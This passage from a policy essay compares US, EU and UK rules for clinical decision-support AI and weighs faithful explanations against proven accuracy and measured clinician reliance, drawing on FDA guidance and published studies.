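Most of the recommended disclosures describe the product in general, so they would be the same for every patient. FDA comes close to asking for fidelity in only two passages. In the first, it states that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient will help a clinician understand the basis of the advice. The second gives the example of a program that uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from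 ten clinical sites and discloses its overall performance, but the program fails the independent-review condition, partly because the clinician cannot tell which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

Read literally, this example calls for a faithful feature attribution, since the key variables must be ones that influenced the model's output. But the FDA does not recommend a deletion test, randomisation check or any other test of fidelity, sets no pass mark, and does not discuss the possibility of an explanation misrepresenting the model.

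This gap matters little for software that applies written rules. If a program recommends a kidney treatment by checking the patient against a guideline, showing the guideline and the matching facts also shows how the program worked. With a trained model, the clinical grounds for the advice can differ from its cause. A language model could recommend the same treatment because it followed a misleading hint, as models did on Afolabi and colleagues' exam questions, and then cite a guideline that happens to support it. A clinician could still check the recommendation against the guideline, so the software might well meet the independent-review condition even though its explanation was unfaithful.

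The information condition could favour an unfaithful explanation. The FDA expects recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks, clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. Covington notes that the agency does not address tools that depend on novel data or proprietary algorithms. If a model has learned an unfamiliar pattern from hospital records, a faithful explanation would show that the pattern has no accepted source, and the software could lose its exclusion. An unfaithful explanation that cited a guideline instead would look compliant.

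At a public briefing in March 2026, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that software based on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing to show this. The official said FDA had no specific recommendations about what kind of evidence would be enough, though it might request test results if it doubted that a product qualified. Developers who are unsure can ask FDA for a decision.

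### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a repost of the September 2022 guidance, allows a direct comparison with the current text.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the recommendation condition | Still fails, but FDA does not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
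| Risk score for a disease | Fails the recommendation condition | Treated like a single recommendation |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendation and independent-review conditions | Fail the independent-review condition |
| Automation bias | Helps define both conditions, and may be more likely with a single output | Helps define the independent-review condition; the warning about single outputs is gone |
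| Account of how the software works | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include its logic or methods |
| Presentation | No advice on the amount of detail | Put the most useful information first and avoid overload |

FDA's definition of automation bias has not changed. It covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. In both versions, FDA argues that urgency makes the bias worse by leaving too little time to consider other information.

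Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency still supports this concern with a single aerospace conference paper from 2004. That criticism is fair, but Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with biased predictions is better evidence for the concern.

The evidence for the deleted warning about single outputs is weaker. In 2022, FDA assumed that clinicians would be more likely to accept one answer than to pick uncritically from a list. But Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong advice much more often when it came as a list. This is only one experiment, but it does not support a rule that treats lists as safer.

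The new wording on how the software works has attracted less attention. In 2022, FDA asked developers for a summary of the logic or methods behind the software's recommendations. The guidance now lists that summary only as an example of what a developer could include. FDA officials said in the March briefing that the agency's recommendations for independent review had "not fundamentally changed", and the mammogram example remains, but FDA now asks for slightly less information about the model.

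### One recommendation instead of a list

The new policy on single recommendations changes only FDA's enforcement. FDA still holds that such software fails the recommendation condition, although Cooley describes it as potentially "non-device". The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against the software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other three conditions are met.

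The FDA's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. QCancer, the risk calculator that GPs used in an earlier experiment, resembles the second. Another program may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

Covington points out that FDA does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". If the software itself determines whether the alternatives are improbable, an overconfident model could present one diagnosis when it should list several.

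The policy does not extend to urgent decisions. FDA excuses software that fails the recommendation condition but not software that fails the independent-review condition, and its officials now assess time-critical use under the independent-review condition. Software that predicts heart problems over the next 24 hours therefore remains a device, as does an alarm for sepsis or stroke. In the March briefing, an official added that a 24-hour prediction doesn't always fail. It depends on whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the advice.

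### What FDA expects from software it reviews

Once software counts as a device, FDA considers whether it is safe and effective, not whether an explanation can exempt it from review. The amount of evidence the manufacturer needs depends on the device's risk. Some low-risk devices need no review before sale, most medium-risk devices must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the highest-risk devices need full approval.

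In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers of AI devices test their performance in the intended patients, including relevant subgroups, and report the results. The labelling should describe the model's inputs, outputs, performance and limitations. The agency also expects manufacturers to consider whether users will understand this information and use the device correctly.

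The usual way to check correct use is human factors testing, in which representative users carry out important tasks with the device. FDA's 2016 guidance on these tests recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. A test of that size can reveal a confusing display or a button that people miss, but it is not designed to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice and would usually be too small to do so precisely.

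US regulations set a more demanding test for certain programs that help radiologists find or assess suspicious lesions. They require evidence that readers perform better with the software than without it. This measures how well clinicians perform with the advice, which a test of the model alone cannot do. But average performance can improve even as over-reliance increases, as the example of the 100 scans in the previous section showed.

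FDA also now offers less guidance on clinical evidence for software. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January 2026, one day after issuing new guidance on decision support. The decision support guidance, reissued on 29 January, still lists a document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance among FDA's existing policies and links to the international version.

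The FDA is also looking for better ways to detect problems after a product goes on sale. In September 2025, it asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice (Malek, 2025, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Such monitoring could catch a drop in accuracy like the invented pneumonia model's at the second hospital.

### The consultation on generative AI

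On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images (FDA, 2026). According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two programs in development that write preliminary chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. The FDA granted both a "breakthrough" designation in 2026, which helps developers through review but does not permit them to sell the product.

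The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). One runs from software that only informs to software that acts on its own. The other measures how much harm would follow if someone relied on an incorrect output, but not how likely users are to rely on it. Two displays of the same wrong diagnosis would therefore receive the same score on the second scale, even if one persuaded twice as many doctors.

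FDA proposes evaluating devices before sale through a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. The manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. Given the earlier findings on exam questions, a good benchmark score would be evidence of accuracy and perhaps of correct explanations, but not of their fidelity.

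Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about devices before they are sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency acknowledges that some users might not recognise incorrect outputs and could be harmed by relying on them. It also questions whether adding a line that tells patients to talk to a doctor makes the software's advice any less directive.

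FDA's discussion paper has no legal force, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that it is not even draft guidance. However, the head of FDA's digital health centre has said that the agency's goal is "formal policy guidance". Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the approach would almost certainly also require changes to the law. The article notes that FDA mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote. The discussion paper therefore offers little help to a developer who wants to know whether a language model's explanation is good enough to keep the product outside device regulation.

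Comments closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 and says their advice varied widely. On the closing day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) backed the two-scale approach but asked for refinements. The Chamber wants FDA not to apply the framework to software that does not meet the legal definition of a device, which would leave intact the exclusion for software whose recommendations are explained. It also asks FDA to draw on the experience of healthcare providers, with clinician oversight "central to regulatory design". On 3 November, when FDA was still planning its policy, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on the comments from patients, providers and companies.

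### The EU's two layers of rules

The EU does not exempt software from its medical device rules for explaining its output. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must have clinical evidence that the software is safe and performs as intended, and must reduce the risk of user error.

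The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, so they cover most AI decision support. The main duties on the developer are in three articles:

- Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, any capability to provide information relevant to explaining the output.
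- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the developer must state that level in the instructions.

An unfaithful explanation could make the output harder for users to interpret, so Article 13 arguably implies some degree of fidelity. But it sets no test of fidelity, and the phrase "where applicable" suggests that some systems may not need an explanation function. Article 14 comes closer to regulating reliance than the US independent-review condition does, because it covers the user's ability to resist wrong advice as well as the information on the screen. Yet it does not require the developer to measure whether users do resist wrong advice. A hospital could train every radiologist to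 recognise automation bias without finding out how often they accept the software's mistakes.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Few patients could use this right against a diagnostic tool, because the right covers a list of sensitive uses, not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The list does include emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about eligibility for healthcare services. Even in these cases, a hospital could explain how it used the system without explaining what the model computed.

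The duties in Articles 13 to 15 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duties might never apply in their present form to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed moving these devices to a part of the Act under which the high-risk requirements would apply only through device law.

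### The UK

Great Britain regulates clinical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's current device rules. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), advises that software may fall outside the regulations if it only provides information that a professional uses to make a decision. It may be a medical device if it performs a calculation or interprets data and the professional does not review the raw data.

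This resembles the independent-review condition in US law, except that the MHRA asks whether the professional looks at the patient's data, while the FDA asks whether the professional can examine the basis for the software's recommendation. A persuasive written explanation would therefore do less to change a product's status in Britain than in the US.

British device law requires evidence of safety and performance, but it does not specifically require an explanation of an AI model's output. Manufacturers can certify much standalone software themselves because it falls into the lowest risk class. In 2021, the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada jointly published non-binding principles for machine-learning devices, which recommend considering how the clinician and the model perform together, not only how the model performs alone. The rules may change, since a national commission set up in September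 2025 is advising the MHRA on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

### Predictive tools in American health records

Another US rule, on decision support, can apply to predictive tools whether or not they are medical devices. The federal office that certifies health-record software published it in January 2024, and most of its requirements took effect in January 2025. Developers that supply a predictive tool with their certified software must let users see 31 items of information about the tool, including its purpose, its inputs, the data used to develop it, how the developer tested it and how well it performed.

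Under the rule, developers must disclose information about their predictive tools and assess the tools' risks, including whether users can understand them. The rule does not set a minimum accuracy or require an explanation of each prediction, so a hospital could learn a great deal about a sepsis model without being able to tell why it raised an alarm for a particular patient.

The same rule requires certified systems to let clinicians give feedback on simpler decision support, such as a reminder based on a guideline, and to be able to export a record of the advice and the action taken. These records have the same weakness as the override logs in the previous section. The requirement also does not cover predictive models, where a log could help reveal a fall in accuracy.

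In December 2025, the office proposed removing the disclosure requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. Without them, hospitals would have to negotiate for the same information in their contracts.

### What each provision tests

| Provision | Explanation content | Fidelity | Accuracy | User behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exclusion from device regulation | Yes: clinicians must be able to review the basis for the advice | No test | FDA recommends disclosing validation results; no minimum | Usability testing in some cases |
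| US policy on single recommendations | Same as for the exclusion | No test | Same as for the exclusion | Same as for the exclusion |
| FDA review of AI devices | Labelling on inputs, outputs and limits | No general test | Yes, according to risk | Human factors testing; reader performance for some imaging software |
| FDA paper on generative AI (no legal force) | No specific test proposed | No specific test proposed | Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation | Considers the harm from relying on errors, not how often users do so |
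| EU Medical Device Regulation | Instructions for use | No test | Yes, through clinical evidence | Manufacturer must reduce user error |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 (not yet applicable) | Yes: users must be able to interpret the output | Arguably implied; no test | Instructions must state accuracy | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not yet applicable) | Users must be able to interpret the output | No test | No | Design must support oversight and awareness of automation bias; no measurement of reliance |
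| EU AI Act, Article 15 (not yet applicable) | No | No | Yes: an appropriate level | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for people affected by certain decisions | No test | No | No |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | Instructions for use | No test | Yes, through evidence of performance | Manufacturer must reduce user error |
| US health-record rule (removal proposed) | Facts about the model, not about each prediction | No test | Disclosure only | Feedback records for simpler tools, not predictive models |

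## Should a rule demand faithful explanations or proof of accuracy?

Every clinical tool needs proof of accuracy, but faithful explanations are essential only for some purposes. Auditors, investigators and patients who have been refused care usually need them most, while clinicians deciding whether to follow advice need them less often. The two sides of the published debate agree on more of this than their papers' titles suggest.

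### The case for accuracy

Much of the debate concerns post hoc explanations, which software adds to a finished model's output without changing the model. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current post hoc methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise the objection that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations are more useful for studying a model's general behaviour. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

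Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a similar case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021). They write that developers typically produce a post hoc explanation by training a second, simpler algorithm to imitate the original model's outputs. The user sees the second algorithm's reasons, which may not be the ones that produced the advice, and so gains what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

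They add that a tiny change in an image can produce a very different explanation, which gives doctors good reason to doubt such explanations. They also warn that requiring explanations of reasonable fidelity would exclude models that are hard to approximate. Those may be the most accurate models available for images and genetic sequences.

The objection that explanations reassure without informing fits many of the experiments described earlier, in which explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. But developers can measure how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and some heat maps did much better than random order in deletion tests, so the objection is strongest against explanations that nobody has tested.

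### The comparison with drugs

In the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued for accuracy by comparing AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. In 2022, Liam McCoy and colleagues made a similar argument from evidence-based medicine, which judges a treatment mainly by whether it works in careful studies. Babic and colleagues point out that many doctors don't know the details of those studies either. They prescribe a drug because the FDA has approved it and other experts have examined it.

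Drug trials measure what happens to patients, which an accuracy score does not, so the comparison with drugs supports a more demanding standard than a high score on stored scans. Babic and colleagues accept this. They want regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to put more weight on clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market by a route that did not usually require a clinical trial.

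An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, but a model's inputs change with the scanner, staff and record-keeping. Results from one hospital may therefore apply less well to another for software than for drugs.

Cinà and colleagues object that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because they must know how the machine can fail. This is a good argument for training users, but a weaker one for explaining every output. A radiographer learns the machine's general faults and does not need a new explanation of how it works for each patient.

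### Models that explain themselves

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is as critical of post hoc explanations as Babic and colleagues are, but draws the opposite conclusion, that developers should stop building models that need them. She argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

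In one of her examples, a photograph of a Siberian husky, the saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not why it would assign one label rather than the other.

Her alternative is a model simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. One such list predicts whether a defendant in a Florida county will be arrested again:

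1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict arrest.
3. If the person has more than three previous offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 pieces of information. Doctors have used points scores for decades. Cinà and colleagues cite a similarly simple model for predicting strokes that performed as well as the most accurate algorithms. A model like this guarantees fidelity because the written rules are the ones that produce the output.

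Rudin's argument from imperfect explanations goes too far. Doctors use many blood tests that are sometimes wrong, and they allow for the errors. An explanation can also be correct for one patient without reproducing the whole model, such as when it correctly lists a high lactate result as a factor that raised the sepsis score.

Her claim about accuracy is more persuasive. She finds that simple models often perform as well as complex ones on records made up of meaningful items, such as age and test results. Babic and colleagues agree that complex models may have little advantage on such data. The disagreement is mainly about images. Rudin acknowledges that deep networks have brought major gains there, but she thinks developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

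Even a simple model can be hard to understand, though, as the QCancer chart seems to have been for general practitioners.

Rudin proposes two possible rules. The first would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The second would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Both rules rely on comparing accuracy, so even this argument for faithful explanations depends on good evidence of performance.

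The first rule would be easy to evade, because a company could make a weak attempt at a simple model and report that none was good enough. Rudin herself warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from taking part. The second rule is less demanding and would at least give regulators and hospitals two figures to compare, which critics could use to embarrass a company that had not tried to build a good simple model.

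### Who needs the real reasons?

Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that clinicians cannot justify or contest advice they don't understand, and that opaque models may undermine informed consent. Justifying advice, contesting it and obtaining informed consent involve different people, and not all three require a faithful explanation of each output.

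| Purpose | Who | Is a faithful explanation of the output necessary? | What else could serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a diagnosis | Clinician | Usually not | The scan, further tests, accuracy in similar patients |
| Spotting a wrong entry in the record | Clinician | Very useful | Checking every input |
| Finding a shortcut | Developer or auditor | Useful, but needs confirmation | Editing inputs, testing at other hospitals |
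| Assigning responsibility for an error | Investigator | Yes, but not at the time of the decision | Saved inputs and a copy of the model |
| Consenting to the use of software | Patient | No | Risks, benefits and alternatives |
| Challenging a refusal of scarce treatment | Patient | Yes | No good substitute |

A clinician can contest a diagnosis of pneumonia by reading the film, without knowing why the model suggested it. The model's reasons are more useful when they expose a bad input. Rudin notes that if staff get 1% of COMPAS entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain at least one mistake. With 130 entries per form and independent mistakes, the figure is about 73%. In a hospital, someone might type a potassium level of 45 instead of 4.5. If that entry triggered an alarm, a faithful feature list would show potassium at the top, while an unfaithful one might put the patient's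 age there.

Cinà and colleagues make a related distinction between records and images. A doctor knows what a glucose result means and can consider whether it should matter. A highlighted kidney on a scan is harder to interpret, because the model may have responded to something in that region other than the kidney.

Doctors also need to know what a model leaves out. Rudin gives the example of a judge who must combine a COMPAS score with the seriousness of the current crime, which the score ignores. Similarly, a doctor who knows something alarming about a patient, but not whether the model included it, could count it twice or not at all. But a fixed list of the model's inputs would solve most of this problem without a separate explanation for each patient.

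Rudin claims that the shortcut in Zech and colleagues' X-ray network would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained one. This is too optimistic about busy clinicians, because heat maps helped little in Jabbour's experiment. The claim is more plausible for auditors, who can search for shortcuts as DeGrave and colleagues did. By including explained models, Rudin also concedes that post hoc explanations can help with auditing, where Ghassemi recommends using them.

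After a serious error, an investigator needs to know what happened. Babic and colleagues warn that an approximate explanation could obscure the cause. A hospital that had saved the patient's data and the exact version of the model could rerun the model, changing one input at a time to see what altered the advice. A rule about keeping records would therefore be more useful to investigators than a rule about what appears on the clinician's screen.

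Patients who consent to a drug do not usually need to know how it works, and the same is true of most diagnostic software. Explanations matter more when a model helps decide who receives care. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that uses predicted kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. They favour an interpretable model from the start in this case, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear reasons fixed in advance. A patient turned away could then check whether the hospital had applied its own rule correctly.

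### What an average can hide

Suppose a model is right for 882 of 900 patients in one group and 68 of 100 in another. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so it would pass a rule based only on that figure, even though it is wrong for almost a third of the smaller group.

Scanners can create the same problem. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. The area under the curve fell by an average of 0.05 when models trained on data from one manufacturer or scanning protocol were tested on data from another. How much that loss matters may depend on the use, but a test on only one manufacturer's scanners would miss it. Accuracy can also fall over time as hospitals replace equipment or begin treating different patients.

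Faithful explanations would reveal only some of these failures. If a model loses accuracy because it relies on a scanner's marker, a faithful map could show why, but if it is less accurate on blurrier images, the map might highlight the same gland as before. A rule based on accuracy therefore has to require separate results for important groups, tests at new hospitals and repeated checks after sale.

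Accuracy is still hard to measure in small groups. If a model is right for 32 of 40 patients with a rare condition, its measured accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. A faithful explanation could add evidence that the accuracy figures can't provide, such as evidence that the model was using a cue with no medical meaning.

Cinà and colleagues also defend explanations as a way to discard implausible models before an expensive trial. They point out that trials can be slow, use unrepresentative patients and go out of date. These criticisms are fair, but an explanation cannot show how often a model is wrong, so the remedy for an out-of-date trial is to measure performance again.

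### A 98% fidelity score that hid race and gender

A rule on fidelity would need a test, and a convenient test could be badly misleading. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) demonstrated this in *How do I fool you?* with a model for bail decisions. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender and wanted previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

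The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. It was right on about 83% of held-out cases. They also built three simpler sets of rules to explain it, each of which matched the model's output in at least 97% of cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

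| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's outputs | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations could hide race and gender because other facts about a defendant were correlated with them. The same could happen with the invented pneumonia model. Suppose staff at the first hospital use the portable scanner only for patients too ill to stand. The explanation "the model raises an alarm when the patient is too ill to stand" would match every output there without mentioning the marker. At the second hospital, where every film carries the marker, the explanation would no longer match the model's outputs.

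Only about ten students, none of them clinicians, saw each version, and they judged a whole model rather than advice about one person. Still, the differences in trust are very large. The students had been told that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The researchers used "fidelity" in the narrower sense of matching outputs. By the definition used here, the two most trusted explanations were unfaithful because they omitted what drove the output, so the study does not show that faithful explanations mislead people. A regulator who demanded "98% fidelity" in the narrower sense would have approved the most misleading explanation. Changing a defendant's race in the data and rerunning the model would have shown that this explanation was unfaithful.

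### Heat-map scores and human performance

A second concern is that explanations with better scores may not help people more. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image network had labelled photographs correctly. Half saw photographs of a wide range of objects and animals, and half saw photographs of different dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

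| Display | Objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of whatever stands out in the picture | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The fourth display is the most relevant to the debate about fidelity because a separate network made the map without any information about the classifier, so the map could not explain the classifier's label. People did about as well with this map as with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, they did significantly better with it than with extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the parts of the picture that most support the classifier's answer.

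The network mislabeled two thirds of the pictures, half of them deliberately altered to fool it, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%. People who saw the unrelated map tended to reject more labels, which complicates this comparison. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest to match ordinary use, all three kinds of heat map helped with objects and animals. The unrelated map was one of the three, so fidelity was probably not the reason they helped.

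The researchers also measured how well three automatic scores for the two real heat maps correlated with how often people judged the same pictures correctly. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on objects and animals. In every other comparison they were close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.07.

The three scores in this comparison measured localisation, or how well a heat map overlapped a box that people had drawn around the object, so the result doesn't prove that fidelity scores fail to predict performance. A deletion score might have predicted it better or worse. The comparison also used only pictures that the network had labelled correctly, so it could not show whether higher-scoring maps help people catch mistakes. As few as two people judged each picture with a given display, and such noisy data would weaken any correlation.

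The finding should still concern regulators, because a manufacturer could raise its heat maps' scores on a standard benchmark without helping anyone who uses them.

### What critical-care staff say they want

Clinicians seem to put accuracy first. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024. The interviews included two cases from a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate.

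For each case, participants saw the main factors behind the alert according to two explanation methods. In one case, the first method put the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm at the top of its list, while the second left it out. In the other, both included it but ranked it differently.

These conflicts did not bother participants much if the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff would then examine the patient and work out the cause. Participants worried more about false alarms, which could lead staff to ignore the tool.

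Their answers make sense for an alert, because the right response is to see the patient whatever triggered it. Advice to give a particular drug is different. One senior doctor would trust the tool to list patients who needed attention but not to choose a drug or a dose.

The interviews provide limited evidence about accuracy. Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the prediction was correct, so participants never had to decide whether a strange explanation meant that the alert was false. None of the participants had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as clinicians gain experience with it, but they did not follow anyone over time.

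Participants also did not say that explanations were worthless. Twelve said they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own thinking, and three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them. One doctor preferred a method because it "fits with my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility. A rule based on such judgements could reward explanations that tell clinicians what they already believe.

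A study of ten participants by Nicolson and colleagues gives a little reason to doubt that explanations will make clinicians more willing to adopt AI. Participants rated their comfort with using machine learning to estimate the age of a pregnancy at 4.3 out of 5 before the study and 3.5 after it. The explanations did not prevent this fall, but they may not have caused it either, because participants had by then seen predictions both with and without explanations.

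### Replies since 2025

Cinà and colleagues reply most directly to the case for accuracy, calling the choice between evidence and explanations a false one. They argue that thorough evaluation should be the default and that the need for an explanation should depend on the tool. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need one, but a tool that predicts complications may need one if clinicians are expected to assess its reasons. They also advise developers to use a simple model whenever possible.

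This is close to the position of Babic and colleagues, who accept interpretable models for simple data and insist on them for rationing care. The remaining dispute is about complex models that give diagnostic advice. Cinà and colleagues think clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control over such models, and they see explanations as protection against it. Their paper is a commentary. The experiments with clinicians give little support for relying on individual users to provide that protection, and more for having specialists examine a model before and after its release.

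Accurate language models do not appear to have changed anyone's position so far. In their 2026 review of work on cancer images, Borra and colleagues still defend explanations on the familiar grounds of trust, accountability and hidden bias. But language models make both sides' proposals harder to apply.

Rudin's first rule would have little effect on a program that reads a doctor's notes and suggests diagnoses, because no short list of rules can do the same job. Accuracy is harder to prove when the questions are open-ended and small changes in wording can alter the answer. In Afolabi and colleagues' tests, one misleading line easily swayed the models, a weakness that an accuracy score on ordinary exam questions would not have revealed. Most of the written explanations did not mention the line, so requiring explanations without testing their fidelity would not have exposed the problem.

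## Could a rule rest on measured reliance instead?

Regulators could require manufacturers to measure how clinicians respond to the software's right and wrong advice. These measurements could not replace proof of accuracy, because clinicians may respond sensibly to a model that is too inaccurate to be worth using. But they would show how often clinicians accept the software's mistakes, which tests of accuracy and fidelity cannot do.

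### What the manufacturer would have to do

Before approval, the manufacturer would:

1. recruit clinicians like those who will use the product, with a similar range of experience
2. give them the finished interface, including any explanation that customers will see
3. mix in cases that the model gets wrong, without revealing which they are
4. report how often the clinicians follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

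A second group of clinicians should read the same cases without the software. Suppose they read 70% of the cases the model gets wrong correctly, while clinicians who see the wrong advice read only 40% correctly. The advice would have lowered accuracy on those cases by 30 percentage points. Without the second group, the manufacturer could not tell whether the advice had misled anyone or whether clinicians would have made the same mistakes alone. Researchers often ask each clinician for an answer before showing the advice instead, but that step can change how people use the advice.

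### Proposals and precedents

A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, comes close to proposing this test. It recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the model's result and the final decision, then counting both changes from right to wrong and useful corrections. It also recommends reporting results separately by operator experience.

The same review describes an experiment that shows why tests should have clinicians use the product as they would at work. Twenty operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who was scanning, a variation that a test on stored images would have missed. The model's advice did not improve biopsy decisions (69.8% were right before it and 69.2% after).

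The closest regulatory precedent is the reader study, in which many clinicians interpret the same images with and without the software. According to FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, reader studies usually provide the main evidence for AI devices that support decisions about medical images. The draft recommends that manufacturers set success criteria in advance, hide the test data from the developers and, where relevant, analyse results by users' skill level.

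A manufacturer that has run a reader study already has much of the data for a reliance test. The study would need to include enough cases where the model was wrong and report them separately. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that FDA's device centre still planned to finalise the draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

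Usability testing is another precedent, since it is already used to find mistakes users make with a device. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* criticises the main international standard, IEC 62366-1, for focusing on laboratory conditions, and notes that most such frameworks predate medical AI.

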